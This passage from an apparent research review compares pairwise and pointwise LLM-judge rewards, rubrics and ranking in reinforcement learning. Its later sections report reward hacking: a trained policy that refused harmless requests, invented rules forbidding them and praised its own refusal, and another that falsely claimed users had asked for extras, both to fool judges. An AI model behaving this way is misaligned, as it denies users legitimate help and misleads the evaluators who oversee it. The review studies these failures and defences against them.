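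Wang and colleagues put more weight on stability. When they trained on UnifiedReward's scores, the images became unnaturally dark as the reward rose. With another pointwise model, HPSv2, the images became oversaturated and their quality collapsed at around step 160. Training on win rates derived from UnifiedReward's scores greatly reduced the darkening, so they call relative preference "the key stabilizing factor".

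The evidence for the reduced drift is a set of example images, with no count of how many images were affected. The scores in the table also don't look like over-optimisation. The policy trained directly on UnifiedReward has the lowest UnifiedReward score of the three trained policies, and it beats the starting model on both benchmarks. A policy that had over-optimised UnifiedReward should have the highest UnifiedReward score and do badly elsewhere. The dark images may come from a later point in training than the scores.

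It is also unclear why the conversion would help. Wang and colleagues argue that win rates vary more within a group than scores do, so dividing by the standard deviation no longer magnifies tiny gaps. But win rates magnify tiny gaps too. A better explanation may be that the conversion limits the effect of outliers. In a group of eight, an image that scores far above the rest can get an advantage of up to 2.65 from its score, but only 1.53 from its rank if there are no ties. If a reward model occasionally gave a dark image an extreme score, ranking would weaken the push towards that image.

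Ranking would not help if the reward model consistently preferred dark images, because those images would win most of their comparisons. In another test of Pref-GRPO, Wang and colleagues randomly reversed each pairwise verdict with a probability of 10%, and the policy still scored 67.9 on UniGenBench. Random reversals shrink the expected gaps between win rates by a fifth, but dividing by the standard deviation largely undoes this. The result therefore shows that the method tolerates random errors, but not that it resists a systematic bias such as a preference for dark images.

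### Ranks from a scalar reward model on text

*GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar change on text. It kept a scalar reward model and replaced GRPO's advantages with evenly spaced values based on rank. Whatever the scores, the best rollout in a group gets +2 and the worst gets −2, so a group of four gets +2, +0.67, −0.67 and −2.

They trained Qwen3 policies with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on summarisation and chat, using groups of eight. Both arms of each comparison used the same reward model, which was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model in all but one of these settings. GPT-5 compared the two policies' responses at matching points in training.

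The policies trained on ranks won 55%, 53% and 57% of the comparisons on summarisation, from the smallest policy to the largest, and 51%, 53% and 53% on chat. These figures are averages over all the published checkpoints and sampling temperatures, and individual results ranged from 46% to 62%. If the two methods were equally good, all six averages would favour ranks only about one time in 64, so the gains are probably real, but they are small. The repeated measurements sampled new responses from the same trained policies, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

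Ranks also changed the strength of the updates. With eight rollouts, the average squared advantage is 1.71 under Choi and colleagues' method and 1 under GRPO. The typical advantage is therefore 31% larger, which makes the KL penalty relatively weaker and may act like a higher learning rate. Choi and colleagues point out that their policies' KL divergence rises faster as a result. Spacing the ranks between +1.53 and −1.53 would have matched GRPO's average squared advantage and removed this confound.

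The policies trained on ranks reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps, which could explain much of their advantage. When Choi and colleagues compared checkpoints from that point with the final GRPO policies, their win rates were only 50% to 53%. Training on ranks may therefore have brought the policy to about the same quality sooner, without making it better in the end.

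In both experiments, the policy trained on relative results also scored higher on the original reward model than the policy trained on that model's scores. This fits the idea that ranking makes training more efficient, but doesn't support the idea that it keeps the policy from over-optimising the reward model.

### Do these results apply to written criteria?

Neither experiment used a judge with a rubric. The conversion is riskier with such a judge because rubric totals tie far more often than scalar scores. In the first GRPO example, the two middle rollouts had equal rewards and got the same advantage, +0.33. Ranking every rollout separately would give one of them +0.67 and the other −0.67, based only on how the program breaks ties. To avoid this, a developer would need to count a tie as half a win.

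Ranking also can't reproduce the benefit OpenRS gets from reading both responses before writing the criteria. A pointwise judge sees only one response at a time, so ranking its scores cannot reveal a difference it missed. OpenRS also uses graded scores against an anchor, not ranks. Its gain over the scalar model therefore probably has little to do with the effect Choi and colleagues measured.

### Comparing with the same judge and rubric

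ArenaRL is a closer test of whether comparing responses helps on text tasks. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with their seeded knockout and with two pointwise baselines, GRPO and GSPO, which used the same judge models and rubrics. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that applies clipping to whole responses instead of single tokens. The tasks were travel planning, researching and writing reports with web tools, and ordinary writing.

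| Training | Travel: win rate (%) | Research: valid answers (%) | Research: win rate when valid (%) | Writing: average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 16.4 | 32 | 16.7 | 72.2 |
| Pointwise, GRPO | 16.4 | 17 | 25.2 | 73.6 |
| Pointwise, GSPO | 17.2 | 21 | 25.2 | 73.0 |
| ArenaRL | 41.8 | 99 | 64.3 | 80.3 |

The tournament produced far larger gains than ranking scores did, but it did more than replace scores with ranks. It also let the judge read the reasoning and tool calls as well as the answer, and it assessed every rollout more than once.

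ArenaRL and the pointwise baselines may also have used different group sizes. ArenaRL's 41.8% on travel planning matches its result with groups of sixteen, and it reached 32.5% with groups of eight. If the baselines used groups of eight, the larger groups would account for about nine of the 25 points by which ArenaRL beat GRPO. Even with groups of eight, though, training that compared each rollout with a single anchor reached 27.8%, well above either baseline.

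On the research tasks, the most striking difference is how often the policy finished. Many runs filled the context window before producing an answer, and pointwise training made this more common. The win rates cover only valid answers, so GRPO's 25.2% is based on about 17 responses. If a missing answer counted as a loss, ArenaRL would win about 64% of the time, GRPO about 4% and the supervised model about 5%.

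Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the weakness of scalar scores on long tasks. But a judge that reads the whole process can also penalise wasteful searching, which a judge that reads only the answer cannot detect. A penalty for running out of space might also have helped the baselines, which had none, so the research results don't show how much of the gain came from comparing.

The writing results are the best evidence that the gain comes from comparing, because these tasks involve no tool use and unfinished research doesn't affect the scores. ArenaRL scored 6.7 points higher than GRPO on average over three public benchmarks. These benchmarks score each response separately, so they do not favour a policy just because it trained on comparisons. But the gain was uneven. On HelloBench, ArenaRL led GRPO by 8.9 points on summarisation and 7.6 on heuristic text generation, while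 the two tied at 79.1 on question answering.

OpenRS used different benchmarks and a much larger policy than the other study, and its pairwise arm beat its pointwise arm by only 1.9 points. Both studies found that comparing helps, but their estimates of how much differ. In both, the judge used written criteria in every pairwise run, so neither shows whether comparing would help as much without them.

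### Adding criteria to a pointwise judge

The clearest evidence on criteria comes from Rubrics as Rewards. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO with groups of sixteen responses. In one arm, gpt-4o-mini scored each response from 1 to 10. In another, it did the same but was also given a rubric for the prompt. Both arms used the same judge and scored each response separately, so the rubric was the main difference between them.

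Rubrics improved scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. These gains are relative, so a 31% gain on a score of 24 would be about seven points.

A stronger language model that had seen a reference answer wrote most of the rubrics, so they gave the judge information as well as criteria. A smaller experiment, with 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing, helps separate the effects of the two.

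| HealthBench score (%) | No reference answer | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mark without a rubric | 23.9 | 31.7 |
| Mark with a rubric | 32.0 | 35.9 |

In the right-hand column, the judge without a rubric read the reference answer itself, while the judge with a rubric received criteria based on it. Criteria raised the score by 8.1 points when no reference was available, but by only 4.2 when there was one. A reference answer alone raised the score by 7.8 points. Much of a rubric's benefit can therefore come from information that a developer could give the judge in another way.

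Criteria also helped when they contained no outside knowledge. When gpt-4o-mini wrote the rubrics without reference answers, the policy scored 32.7%, 8.8 points more than when the same model graded without a rubric. Even rubrics written by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model led to a score of 31.9%. Writing the criteria in advance may have made the judge more consistent, because it then applied the same standard to all sixteen rollouts.

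The details of the rubric mattered less. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%. Removing the labels that marked some criteria as more important raised it to 38.8%, and removing the criteria about common mistakes made no difference. Two sets of results for what appears to be the same training setup gave scores of 35.9% and 37.2%, so a gap of one or two points means little.

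The evaluation probably favours rubrics because HealthBench also grades responses against written criteria, and gpt-4o-mini supplied both the rewards and the grades. A policy that learned to mention everything a rubric might include would score well in both training and evaluation. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is more convincing because multiple-choice answers are either right or wrong, but that gain is also much smaller. None of these arms used a scalar reward model, so the study can't show whether a judge with a rubric trains better policies than a scalar model does.

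### Criteria that make the reward worse

Criteria do not always help. In *ACTREVIEW*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to review scientific papers in two tasks, first identifying a weakness and then suggesting how to fix it. After training the model on examples, they compared three pointwise rewards, with GPT-5.4 as the judge and groups of eight.

| Reward | Diagnosis: accuracy | Diagnosis: overall | Suggestions: actionability | Suggestions: overall |
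|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 62.1 | 59.4 | 65.2 | 62.8 |
| One fixed rubric for each task | 60.0 | 60.7 | 64.1 | 61.0 |
| Judge without a rubric | 65.8 | 65.1 | 72.4 | 68.7 |
| A rubric for each case | 68.5 | 69.3 | 77.6 | 73.4 |

On average, the policy trained with the fixed rubric scored 6.6 points lower than the one trained without a rubric, and slightly lower than the model before reinforcement learning. The policy trained with rubrics written for each case scored 4.2 points higher than the one trained with the judge alone. Ma and colleagues explain that a generic rubric can't specify which evidence, experiment or part of the paper matters. Gunjal and colleagues also found that a fixed list of general criteria did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

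The case-specific rubrics had other advantages. To write each one, GPT-5.4 read several of the model's attempts, a reference review written by a person and one it had written itself. The final rubrics contained hard requirements, and a response that broke one got no reward. The improvement could therefore have come from more specific criteria, the information in the references, knowledge of the model's usual mistakes or the hard requirements. GPT-5.4 also gave the rewards and graded the policies in this comparison. Human reviewers preferred the final system to most other models, but the published human results don't compare the three rewards.

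These rubrics are a middle case between criteria written for a prompt and criteria written for a pair of responses. Like OpenRS, Ma and colleagues used responses to decide what to look for. But they wrote each rubric before reinforcement learning and applied it to every rollout, so all the scores use the same standard. A developer may therefore get some of the benefit of OpenRS's pair-specific criteria without comparing responses during training. Testing this would require another arm with case-specific rubrics written without seeing the model's responses.

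### Changing the judge

Gunjal and colleagues also trained policies with judges of different sizes, with and without a rubric. The policies scored 0.220 to 0.254 without a rubric and 0.250 to 0.279 with one. The weakest policy trained without a rubric had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as its judge. Giving that judge a rubric raised the policy's score by 0.047, to about 0.267, which is higher than the score of any policy trained without one.

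Good criteria can therefore make up for a smaller judge, at least when a stronger model writes them. Gunjal and colleagues also conclude that rubrics make results less dependent on the choice of judge. The training scores only weakly support this, since the gap between the best and worst judges shrank only from 0.034 to 0.029.

They found a clearer effect when they tested the judges directly. Each judge scored answers approved by medical practitioners and deliberately flawed versions of the same answers. Rubrics made every judge better at giving the approved answer a higher score, and the smaller judges improved most. But, as with Xie and colleagues' probes, a more accurate judge doesn't always train a better policy.

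All of these runs used pointwise rewards. OpenRS trained policies with only its 235-billion-parameter judge, and ArenaRL kept the same judge models throughout, so none of these results show whether a pairwise judge needs to be large to train a good policy. Size could matter more for comparison than for scoring, because small judges are often more prone to position bias, or it could matter less, if picking the better of two responses is easier than scoring each one accurately.

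### Systems that change everything at once

Zhang and colleagues report that Writing-Zero improved performance on open-ended writing, though they consider its win-or-loss signal too coarse. Writing-Zero replaced the judge, the format and the training algorithm together, so an improvement over a scalar model with ordinary GRPO couldn't be attributed to any one of these changes. Rubric-ARM has a similar problem, because it trains both the model that writes the criteria and the judge that applies them.

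The table below lists which factors differ between the arms of each experiment. None of these experiments trains text policies under all four combinations of scoring or comparing, with or without criteria. Gunjal and colleagues' two main arms cover pointwise scoring with and without criteria. Two more arms, in which gpt-4o-mini compared the same policy's responses with and without the rubrics, would cover the other two combinations.

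| Experiment | Scores replaced by ranks or win rates | Two responses in one call | Criteria | Judge or reward model | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: scores or their win rates (images) | Yes | No | No | No | None apparent |
| Wang and colleagues: converted scores or pairwise model (images) | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Number of assessments |
| Choi and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No | Size of advantages |
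| Zhang and colleagues: ArenaRL or pointwise | Yes | Yes | No | No | Material read, number of assessments, perhaps group size |
| Jia and colleagues: pairwise or pointwise OpenRS | No | Yes | Partly | Probably not | Perhaps the training algorithm |
| Gunjal and colleagues: with or without a rubric | No | No | Yes | No | Reference answers in some arms |
| Gunjal and colleagues: judges of different sizes | No | No | Yes | Yes | None apparent |
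| Ma and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No | References, model's own attempts, hard requirements |

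## Can a policy learn to exploit a pairwise judge with written criteria?

Language models gave most of the scores in these experiments, so some of the gains may come from policies that learned to score well with these judges without writing better responses. Supporters of written criteria expect them to make this harder, because each criterion states what earns the points. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) call such rewards "harder to game" but add that it was still unclear whether they reduce over-optimisation.

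*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score for a response as q + b + e, where q is the response's true quality, b is the judge's bias in its favour and e is random error. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the average of b instead of q. If a comparison works like the difference between two such scores, a bias that favours both responses equally cancels out. But rollouts in a group differ, so the one with slightly more padding or self-praise has an advantage, and training makes responses like it more likely.

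### Winning without being better

A response can satisfy the words of a criterion but not its purpose. A plan for Lisbon might earn the points for naps by writing "nap" next to two o'clock every day, even though it also puts the family on a boat at that time. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes early signs of this problem, including models that fooled the judges checking the rubric by writing long evaluations of their own work. The paper also explains that the fault can lie with the judge or with the rubric. A weak judge may give credit for the naps where a stronger one would notice the boat, and using a better judge fixes this. It does not fix a rubric that leaves something out, which can lead even a strong judge to favour a response that judges without a rubric rate worse overall.

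OpenRS writes new criteria for each pair of responses, so its policy can't learn a fixed list. However, the meta-rubric stays the same throughout training, and the policy can learn what the meta-rubric tends to reward. The OpenRS policy's vivid metaphors and strong opinions could be a real improvement, or the policy could have learned them only because the meta-rubric tends to reward them.

Judges also have biases that the written criteria don't cover. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* lists preferences for responses in a certain position, longer responses and the judge's own writing. A policy can learn to write at length, sound confident or imitate the judge's style. It can't choose where its response appears in the judge's prompt, so position bias adds noise to the reward but gives the policy little to exploit.

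A judge's preference for its own style could matter most when the judge is a copy of the policy. *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (Breunig, 2025) describes how one instance of Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, wrote responses and another scored them in pairs against written rubrics. One rubric rewarded brevity, which should counter a preference for length, but rubrics can only counter preferences that their writers know about.

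Comparing responses within a group can also hide exploitation, because the group's average win rate stays at one half even when quality falls. If a trick always beats an honest response, the incentive to use it does not weaken as the trick spreads.

### The gold-judge study

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested how well policies can exploit judges. They followed Gao and colleagues' work on scalar reward models and used the language model gpt-oss-120b as the "gold" judge, whose judgments they treated as correct.

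1. The gold judge scored responses from a public preference dataset on a scale from 0 to 9, which produced about 164,000 training examples.
2. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict these scores. Non-reasoning judges gave a score immediately. Reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and then improved through reinforcement learning.
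3. These judges supplied the rewards for training small policies based on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Training used GRPO with groups of eight and ran for up to 1,200 steps.
4. The gold judge graded the policies on 1,000 new prompts.

Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually earned the maximum score from their own judge, while their scores from the gold judge fell. Larger judges raised the gold score's peak and delayed the fall, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it. With reasoning judges, the gold judge's scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

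A judge's agreement with the gold judge did not predict these outcomes. The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 0 means chance agreement and 100 means perfect agreement.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' final scores from gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14 billion, non-reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
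| 8 billion, reasoning, without imitating the gold judge | 86.0 | Low |
| 4 billion, reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8 billion, reasoning | 89.3 | High |

The judge with rubrics had the highest agreement of the five, but policies still learned to exploit it. The gold judge wrote a rubric for each prompt, so the criteria came from the same source as the final grades. This is strong evidence that explicit criteria don't prevent reward hacking, although the judge with rubrics scored responses one at a time and did not reason.

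Training with reasoning judges led to high scores from the gold judge, but the Llama policy earned them by misleading that judge, not by giving better answers. Liu and colleagues inspected about 100 of its responses and found that it had learned to consistently refuse harmless requests, invent a rule that forbade them and praise its own refusal. The gold judge's prompt already included rules against manipulation, and rewriting it to target this pattern didn't help.

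The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard v2, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, between Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. It scored only 39.1% on the hard prompts, and the two Qwen policies scored lower on the benchmark. Rufus-Air reported its largest gain on the same creative-writing section. Nothing suggests that its policy used such a trick, but a high score on this section can't rule that out.

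### The pairwise experiments

All of those judges scored responses separately. In a smaller experiment, Liu and colleagues trained two Llama-3.1-8B policies, one with a non-reasoning pairwise judge and one with a reasoning pairwise judge. Both judges were built from Qwen3-8B. Each rollout's reward was its win rate against the others in its group. They tracked progress by comparing the policies with GPT-4o. Training took about six times as long as with a pointwise judge, so they did not run larger experiments.

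The non-reasoning judge matched the gold judge's choice in 90.0% of pairs and the reasoning judge in 94.8%. As before, the gold judge's scores fell for the policy trained with the non-reasoning judge, while the policy trained with the reasoning judge scored highly by manipulating its judges. Pairwise comparison therefore doesn't prevent exploitation by itself, even though win rates seemed to reduce the darkening of images in Pref-GRPO.

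In a trick suited to comparisons, the second policy claimed that the user had asked for extra things, then provided them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as real requirements, which biased it towards the manipulative response. On Arena-Hard v2, the policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, about level with o3. The pointwise policy scored only 39.1% on hard prompts, but its judge had half as many parameters, so the pairwise format may not explain the difference.

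This trick could be a particular problem for OpenRS because its judge reads both responses before it writes the criteria, so a false requirement in one response could end up in the rubric. Writing the criteria from the prompt alone would prevent this, but it made the OpenRS judge less accurate. Liu and colleagues did not train a policy with a pairwise judge that used prompt-specific rubrics, so their experiments don't show how the trick would affect OpenRS. Jia and colleagues trained for only 149 steps. In the pointwise experiments, the gold judge's scores began to climb quickly only after at least 700 steps, so a short run may end before the policy finds such a trick.

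### Errors at the top of the scale

A judge that is right about 95% of pairs can train a policy this bad because training concentrates on the responses with the highest scores. *Chasing the Tail* shows how much more errors at the top of the scale matter. Zhang and colleagues assume that the true quality of the starting model's responses is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a response of quality 0.8 beats 80% of them. A flawed judge gives out scores with the same even spread, but to the wrong responses. If training finds the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β, its true win rate against the starting model is

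W = ∫ q(u) exp(u/β) du / (β (exp(1/β) − 1))

where the integral runs from 0 to 1 and q(u) is the true quality of responses that the judge scores u.

With β = 0.1, a perfect judge produces a win rate of 90%. A judge that reverses the order of the best tenth of responses lowers the win rate by 1 percentage point, and reversing the worst tenth instead has an effect about 8,000 times smaller. A judge that reverses the entire top half produces over-optimisation. The win rate rises from 56% to 63% as β falls from 1 to 0.2, then drops to 60% at β = 0.1 and 55% at β = 0.05.

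Zhang and colleagues conclude that a judge must above all distinguish excellent responses from great ones. But a terrible response with a top score does even more harm, because the formula weights errors by the judge's score, not by true quality. Suppose a judge ranks everything correctly except the worst 1% of responses, which it puts at the top. It still orders 98% of random pairs correctly, but the policy's win rate falls from 81% at β = 0.1 to 37% at β = 0.01, which is worse than the starting model. The invented refusals in the gold-judge study fit this pattern, since they were bad responses that received near-perfect scores.

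Zhang and colleagues refined their rubrics to help judges rank strong responses. GPT-4.1 first wrote criteria from the prompt alone. It then read the two highest-scoring responses from a pool written by other models, added criteria that distinguished them, and repeated the process with the new rubric. Two strong answers to one medical prompt tied until the rubric required urgent imaging, which only one mentioned.

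They used these rubrics to train Qwen3-8B-Base, with GPT-4.1-mini checking each criterion. GPT-4.1 then compared the policy's responses with those of Qwen3-8B, the fully trained version of the same model. In the table, "great" responses come from Gemini 2.5 Pro or similarly strong models, and "good" ones come from the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

| Training | General: win rate (%) | Health: win rate (%) | Finance: win rate (%) |
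|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating great responses, no reinforcement learning | 35.9 | 25.8 | 26.0 |
| Criteria from the prompt alone | 31.3 | 21.7 | 37.2 |
| Refined with one pair of good responses | 33.5 | 22.4 | 39.1 |
| Refined with one pair of great responses | 36.8 | 26.5 | 42.2 |
| Refined with four varied pairs of great responses | 39.7 | 34.4 | 49.6 |

Refining the rubrics raised the win rate by 8 to 13 points and the HealthBench score from 0.300 to 0.351. In longer runs on health and finance, policies trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then declined rapidly. The most refined rubrics delayed the decline until late in training but did not prevent it. They still ranked only 47.9% of pairs of strong responses correctly, up from 40.3%, with ties counted as errors.

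GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and also judged the comparisons behind the win rates, so the win rates can't be used to detect its blind spots. The rewards were also pointwise, and the main experiments compare rubrics with each other rather than with a scalar reward model. Still, the results support OpenRS's use of criteria that separate two responses. Zhang and colleagues themselves consider writing rubrics during training too inefficient for large-scale use.

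### Judges that prefer AI prose

A judge may also favour the kind of prose that language models write. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, a report from Meta, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this with academic papers. They removed one section from each paper, such as the introduction, and had Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 write a replacement of similar length. The same two models then compared the replacements with the originals in both orders, and preferred the AI version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When a judge instead scored each version against a rubric generated for that section, the AI version won every time.

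The criteria strengthened the judge's preference for the replacements because the initial rubrics were long lists of what each section should mention. They rewarded replacements that crammed in material from the whole paper and penalised the human authors for deliberately leaving it out.

Li and colleagues assume that the human sections are better but do not report asking human readers to compare them with the replacements. A judge's preference for AI writing does not by itself prove bias. Inside Higher Ed's *AI Article Review “Better Than Humans at Their Best”* (2026) describes a Harvard study in which GPT-5.5 preferred AI-written peer reviews to human ones in every pair. Three former journal editors read ten of the pairs and preferred the AI reviews 87% of the time. Thoroughness probably matters more in a peer review than in an introduction, so human readers might disagree with the judges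 about paper sections.

Li and colleagues then revised the instructions for writing rubrics until human sections scored higher than AI ones. On five held-out papers, the average score gap (human minus AI) rose from −4.2 to +2.76. They trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on these rubrics, wrote a second set to target its remaining weaknesses, and trained it again. They used a third set only for testing. In the table, GPT-5.6 is the judge and the human sections score 10.

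| Version of the Qwen model | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics (testing only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After training | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |

Training raised the score by 3.2 points on the first rubrics but by only 1.2 on the third. Part of the larger gain may come from the model exploiting criteria it had trained on, so the smaller gain is better evidence of real improvement. Most of the other models tested scored above 10 on the second rubrics, so the revised criteria did not reliably favour human writing.

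The human check was small. The researchers blindly compared sections that the trained and untrained models had written for the researchers' own papers, and preferred the trained model's by 16 to 2. Chance would rarely produce such a result, but the raters had worked on the method, and they didn't compare the model's sections with the human originals. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), a news report on the September blog post in which Meta first described the work, reports a total of 38 human judgments. The other 20 compared stories and favoured the trained model by 19 to 1. On Wikipedia articles, training raised the model's score under Meta's rubrics only from 2.7 to 4.0, compared with 10 for human writing.

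### How well the defences work

Li and colleagues' judges saw the responses in both orders and still preferred AI prose. Swapping the order could stop a trick that works in only one order, but neither Li and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues trained matching policies with and without the swap.

Controlling length addresses only one of a judge's biases. According to Novaknown, replacement sections in Meta's early tests were two or three times as long as the originals. Judges still preferred the AI versions after Meta asked for a length within about 15% of the original. In the gold-judge study, Liu and colleagues also report the pairwise policy's Arena-Hard scores without the benchmark's adjustment for style features such as length and formatting. The policy won more than 95% of comparisons without the adjustment, against 90.8% and 86.2% with it, so most of its advantage didn't depend on those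 features.

Self-praise doesn't affect pass/fail gates, but they cover only what a program can check. The Llama policy refused one request for a response of at least 350 words. A word-count gate might have passed the refusal anyway, because its invented rules and self-praise added words. Li and colleagues found strong evidence for program checks in a separate coding experiment. When they selected training tasks with a language-model judge instead of by running tests, the trained model's average score fell from 34.0 to 25.0. That experiment tested how to choose training data for tasks with checkable answers, so it doesn't show how well gates protect an open-ended reward.

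Training experiments directly support revising the criteria, though in *Chasing the Tail* revision only delayed over-optimisation. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing a rubric's flaws before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead leaves out randomly chosen criteria at each step, so the policy has no fixed rubric to exploit. The changing criteria in OpenRS might have a similar effect, but Jia and colleagues' experiment did not test this.

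Developers can use an evaluator withheld from training to check whether a policy is exploiting its judge. Every 20 steps, *Rubric Dropout* has the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same responses. A constant gap between their scores may only mean that one judge is stricter, but a growing gap suggests hacking. This test would have detected the policies that exploited the non-reasoning judges in the gold-judge study, but not the invented refusals, because both judges' scores rose together in that case.

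Several withheld judges from different families should be harder to fool. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses a panel of three. Liu and colleagues' results don't show how much such a panel would help, because gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 both come from OpenAI. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) checked its results with two extra judges that had no rubric. They disagreed on about 12% of items, which the paper takes as evidence that they scored independently. But two judges that disagree on some responses can still share a weakness that a policy could exploit.

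Liu and colleagues found the invented refusals by reading the responses. Reading even a small sample can reveal an obvious trick. If 5% of responses contain it, a random sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one. Subtler faults, such as an introduction that covers too much, require expert readers and many more comparisons.

Language models can't yet replace those experts. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), a judge built with expert guidance matched experts better than judges built without it did. But its ratings of how well responses used sources correlated only 0.37 with the experts' ratings.

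In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) propose a way to use experts sparingly. They train a policy against a proxy reward until over-optimisation begins, collect fresh expert feedback, update the proxy and resume training. Experts can then correct the proxy's errors on the kinds of responses the policy has recently learned to write.
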